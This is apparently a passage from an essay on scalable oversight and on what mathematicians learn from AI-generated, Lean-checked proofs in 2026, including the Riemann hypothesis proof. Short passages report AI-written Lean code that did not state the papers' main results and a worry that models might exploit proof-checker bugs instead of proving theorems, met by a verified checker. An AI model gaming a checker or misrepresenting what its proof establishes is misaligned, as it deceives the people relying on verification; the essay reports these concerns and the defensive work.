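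In Willis's exercise, the advisers answered only the questions they were asked and did not respond to each other. The honest adviser therefore had no chance to point out the flaw, which an opponent in a debate could do.

### A verdict or knowledge

In most of these studies, the judges reached a verdict. GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every answer its advisers agreed on, including the many wrong ones. It accepted true and false conclusions equally readily, so its verdicts were not convictions held for good reason. It would also need the advisers again for the next question.

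The judges that benefited in Elasky and colleagues' experiment usually worked through the critic's objection themselves, for example by running a suggested input through the program or comparing a puzzle's rule with one of its examples. A judge that finds an input on which a program fails has a sound reason to reject the program and understands at least part of what is wrong with it. But these judges were language models whose weights did not change, so they kept nothing for later problems.

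People may have learned something lasting from judging the debates, but the results on related questions don't settle this. A better experiment would have one group judge a series of debates, another read a plain explanation of each correct answer, and a third simply practise on the questions. All three would then answer new questions without help, some on the same topics and some on new ones. If the first group did better only on the old topics, it would have learned facts. If it also did better on the new topics, that would suggest that watching experts attack each other's arguments had taught people how to assess arguments.

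The chess games could have included a similar test. Alex knew he was playing better than usual while the advisers were there, but nobody had him play the computer again without them.

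## What mathematicians have learned from machine proofs

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules, so it can't be misled by a persuasive lie as a judge can. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems and supplied proofs that such programs could check. Mathematicians could be sure within a day that the most famous result was true, long before they could explain why.

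### An older dispute about colouring maps

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer then checked. Another team later reduced the number to 633. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem among those whose proofs computers have checked down to the basic rules of logic. None of this work produced a short explanation of why four colours are always enough.

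In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the controversy over this proof arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

Thurston had seen the difference in his own career. Early on, he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, that other people left the subject, although he thought plenty remained to be discovered. His papers relied on background ideas that few readers shared. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought about them, and the subject flourished. He concluded that other mathematicians had most wanted his way of thinking, not his proof of the main theorem. This is one man's account of two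 subjects that may have differed in other ways, but they had the same teacher, and the correctness of his theorems was not the problem in either.

### What Lean guarantees

Most of the 2026 proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, its large library of computer-checked mathematics.

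An even number equals some number added to itself. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, we can write them as *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*. Then *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), so the sum is even too. A reader sees the regrouping at a glance, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts it only if each rearrangement follows from a rule already proved, such as the rule that *r* + *s* equals *s* + *r*.

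If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that readers need to run some tests before relying on AI-written code. For about 38 of 290 theorems, the code didn't state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only the paper's Corollary 5.4, though OpenAI had never said that the code proved more.

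The kernel can also contain mistakes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model attempt this without being asked. He responded by writing a new checker and proving that it could not accept a false proof.

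A mathematician who knows only that Lean has accepted a proof is much like the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof, certain of the result but no better prepared for the next problem. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, however, a Lean proof contains the whole argument for anyone able to follow it.

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from a simple sum:

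ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

For *s* = 2 the total is π²/6. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a public guide that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request, explains that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value. The function therefore contains information about how the primes are spread out. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½.

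On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. A person reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it all.

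The next day, Lean's experts certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Mathematicians were certain the theorem was true well before they understood why. Alpöge released the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

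People began explaining and rewriting the proof almost immediately:

| Date in 2026 | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 21 November | A 164-page guide by Michael Rubinstein |
| 22 November | A 265-page version of the guide |
| 25 November | A rewritten proof in 76,000 lines, with a "readable edition" of about 300,000 |
| By 30 November | A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, a 45-page outline of the rewritten proof, and an extension of the method by the company Axiom |
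| 1 December | A lecture by Jack Thorne to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge |
| 2 December | A short derivation by Olga Holtz |

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the rewritten proof has passed the same kinds of checks as the original. At ten seconds a line, its compact edition would take about 26 working days to read and its readable edition about 104. The readable edition's intended readers apparently need four times as many lines, so shortening a proof does not necessarily make it easier to follow.

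### Where the explanations stop

Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the proof, divides it into three stages. The first limits a total that measures how far the primes stray from their expected frequency. Over certain long stretches of numbers, this total can't grow much faster than the square root of *x*, where *x* is how far one has counted.

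The second stage uses this limit to rule out zeros with a real part above ½. Roughly, each zero adds a wave to the total, and a zero with real part 0.6 would add one that grows like *x*^0.6. At *x* = 10^20, that is 10^12, a hundred times the square root, so the total would eventually exceed the limit. The third stage uses a symmetry. The zeros in question come in pairs on either side of ½, so ruling out those to the right also rules out those to the left.

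The second and third stages use methods number theorists know well. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the limit. The proof uses theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and chains together about √*x* of them. For *x* = 10^20, that is ten billion lifts. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge expected the length to astonish other mathematicians.

The human-readable accounts are weakest at this point. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Adriazola's account lists the steps it assumes without proof. Within two weeks, people could follow how the limit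 leads to the theorem, but they still depended on Lean for the proof of the limit.

These accounts also don't show that people can use the new method. The best evidence would be new results that people prove with it. Axiom extended the method to families of number systems within ten days, assuming three theorems from published papers. But Axiom is an AI company, so its success may be better evidence of what machines can reuse than of what people have learned.

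People learned more from formalising a proof that failed. According to McBurnett, Alessandro Masullo had published a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Debaters may be unable to find the flaw in an argument this long, but writing it out in full for a checker exposed this one. The flaw is also easy to understand, because the proof assumed what it set out to prove.

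### A new construction and a five-page paper

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains an idea that seems to have been new to everyone. To understand the conjecture, imagine that each person in a large group must pick a number from 1 to 100. Each rule links two people's numbers, such as "Ben's number is three more than Ana's", and counting starts again at 1 after 100. If some set of choices obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because Ana's number determines Ben's, Ben's determines the next person's, and there are only 100 numbers to try for Ana.

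In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when a few rules have to be broken. If he is right, then with enough numbers to choose from, even telling whether people can obey 99% of the rules or no more than 1% is NP-hard. This means that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge range of problems that are thought to have no efficient solution.

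OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version, on 6 October 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. But a commentator quoted in another post by theHigherGeometer (2026) complained that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. Within twelve days of the proof's release, one of the commentator's colleagues had asked Claude for a better-written version and received one. The commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

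So a second model could improve on the first one's explanation with very little effort. But a better-written proof is not evidence that anyone has learned the construction, and the commentator still expected that people would need time to write enlightening accounts of the new proofs.

The invariant subspace problem had a much shorter solution. An operator moves the points of a space in a regular way, as a rotation does. The problem is whether every operator of a standard kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller subspace into itself. In finite-dimensional spaces with complex numbers, the answer is yes, because the operator always has a direction that it only stretches or turns in place. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that constructs an operator with no such subspace, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence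 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A specialist can study five pages in full, which nobody can do with 17 million lines. But a reader who follows every step of a counterexample may still not see how anyone would think of it. The paper is also too recent for other mathematicians to have built much on it.

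### The Fields medallists and their critics

In September 2026, before any of these three proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration published by Terence Tao. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories feared that if companies announced solutions faster than people could absorb them, the ideas would never reach students.

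The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so the AI results don't qualify. This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof". Mathematicians have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis whether or not they call Alpöge's code a proof, and nobody in the dispute thinks the code alone explains the result.

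Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who didn't sign the letter, agreed that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), the differences between them (7, 19, 37, 61), and the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next differences were all 6. This didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood polynomials much better than he would have otherwise.

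Gowers refused to sign the declaration because he thinks mathematicians differ in their ultimate aims. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, are drawn more to the problems and value understanding as a means to solve them. This is a fair objection to the declaration's account of mathematicians' motives, but it isn't evidence that machine proofs teach people anything. His own example is of learning without being given the answer.

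Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued instead, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that people could build on machine proofs as they already build on human ones. He pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb. He is right, but his argument is for relying on results without understanding them.

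Alpöge comes closer to describing something he learned from a machine proof. He recognised an argument among OpenAI's earlier results as a weaker form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, and his and Claude's proof derives from Stepanov's method. He has an obvious interest in the story, and it is hard to separate his contribution from Claude's. He had also studied the relevant tools since he was a student, so he had the kind of background that Thurston's readers lacked.

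### Length, new ideas and someone to explain them

There are only three recent cases, and they differ in almost every way, so nobody can say for certain what makes a machine proof easy to absorb. Length clearly matters at the extremes, but it matters less when a good explanation already exists. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the proof followed a 1995 exposition by three mathematicians. People who want to understand the theorem can read that exposition instead of the code.

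New ideas may not be the main obstacle either. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search and argues that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, and Alpöge considered some of the ideas new and shocking, but both describe a proof that draws on an unusually wide range of fields. A reader may therefore be able to learn any one part but not have enough years to learn them all. This is closer to Deutsch's view that the gap can be crossed slowly than to McGinn's view that some concepts are closed to us.

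The remaining factor is whether anyone writes a good exposition, and models have a mixed record at this. McBurnett reports Tao's view that they tend to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. Claude also produced a written version of the Riemann proof of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge looked at its first theorem and found an explanation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

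People have had little incentive to write explanations themselves. Thurston called activities such as exposition and teaching "non-credit-producing". Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that new and compelling explanations get the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received.

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Unlike Go professionals in 2016, who had only AlphaGo's games to study, mathematicians can already question Claude about any step of the proof. They can also ask for a formal version of its answer and check it with Lean. Lean will catch a false answer but not a true one that doesn't address the question, and Tao's complaint is mostly about the latter.
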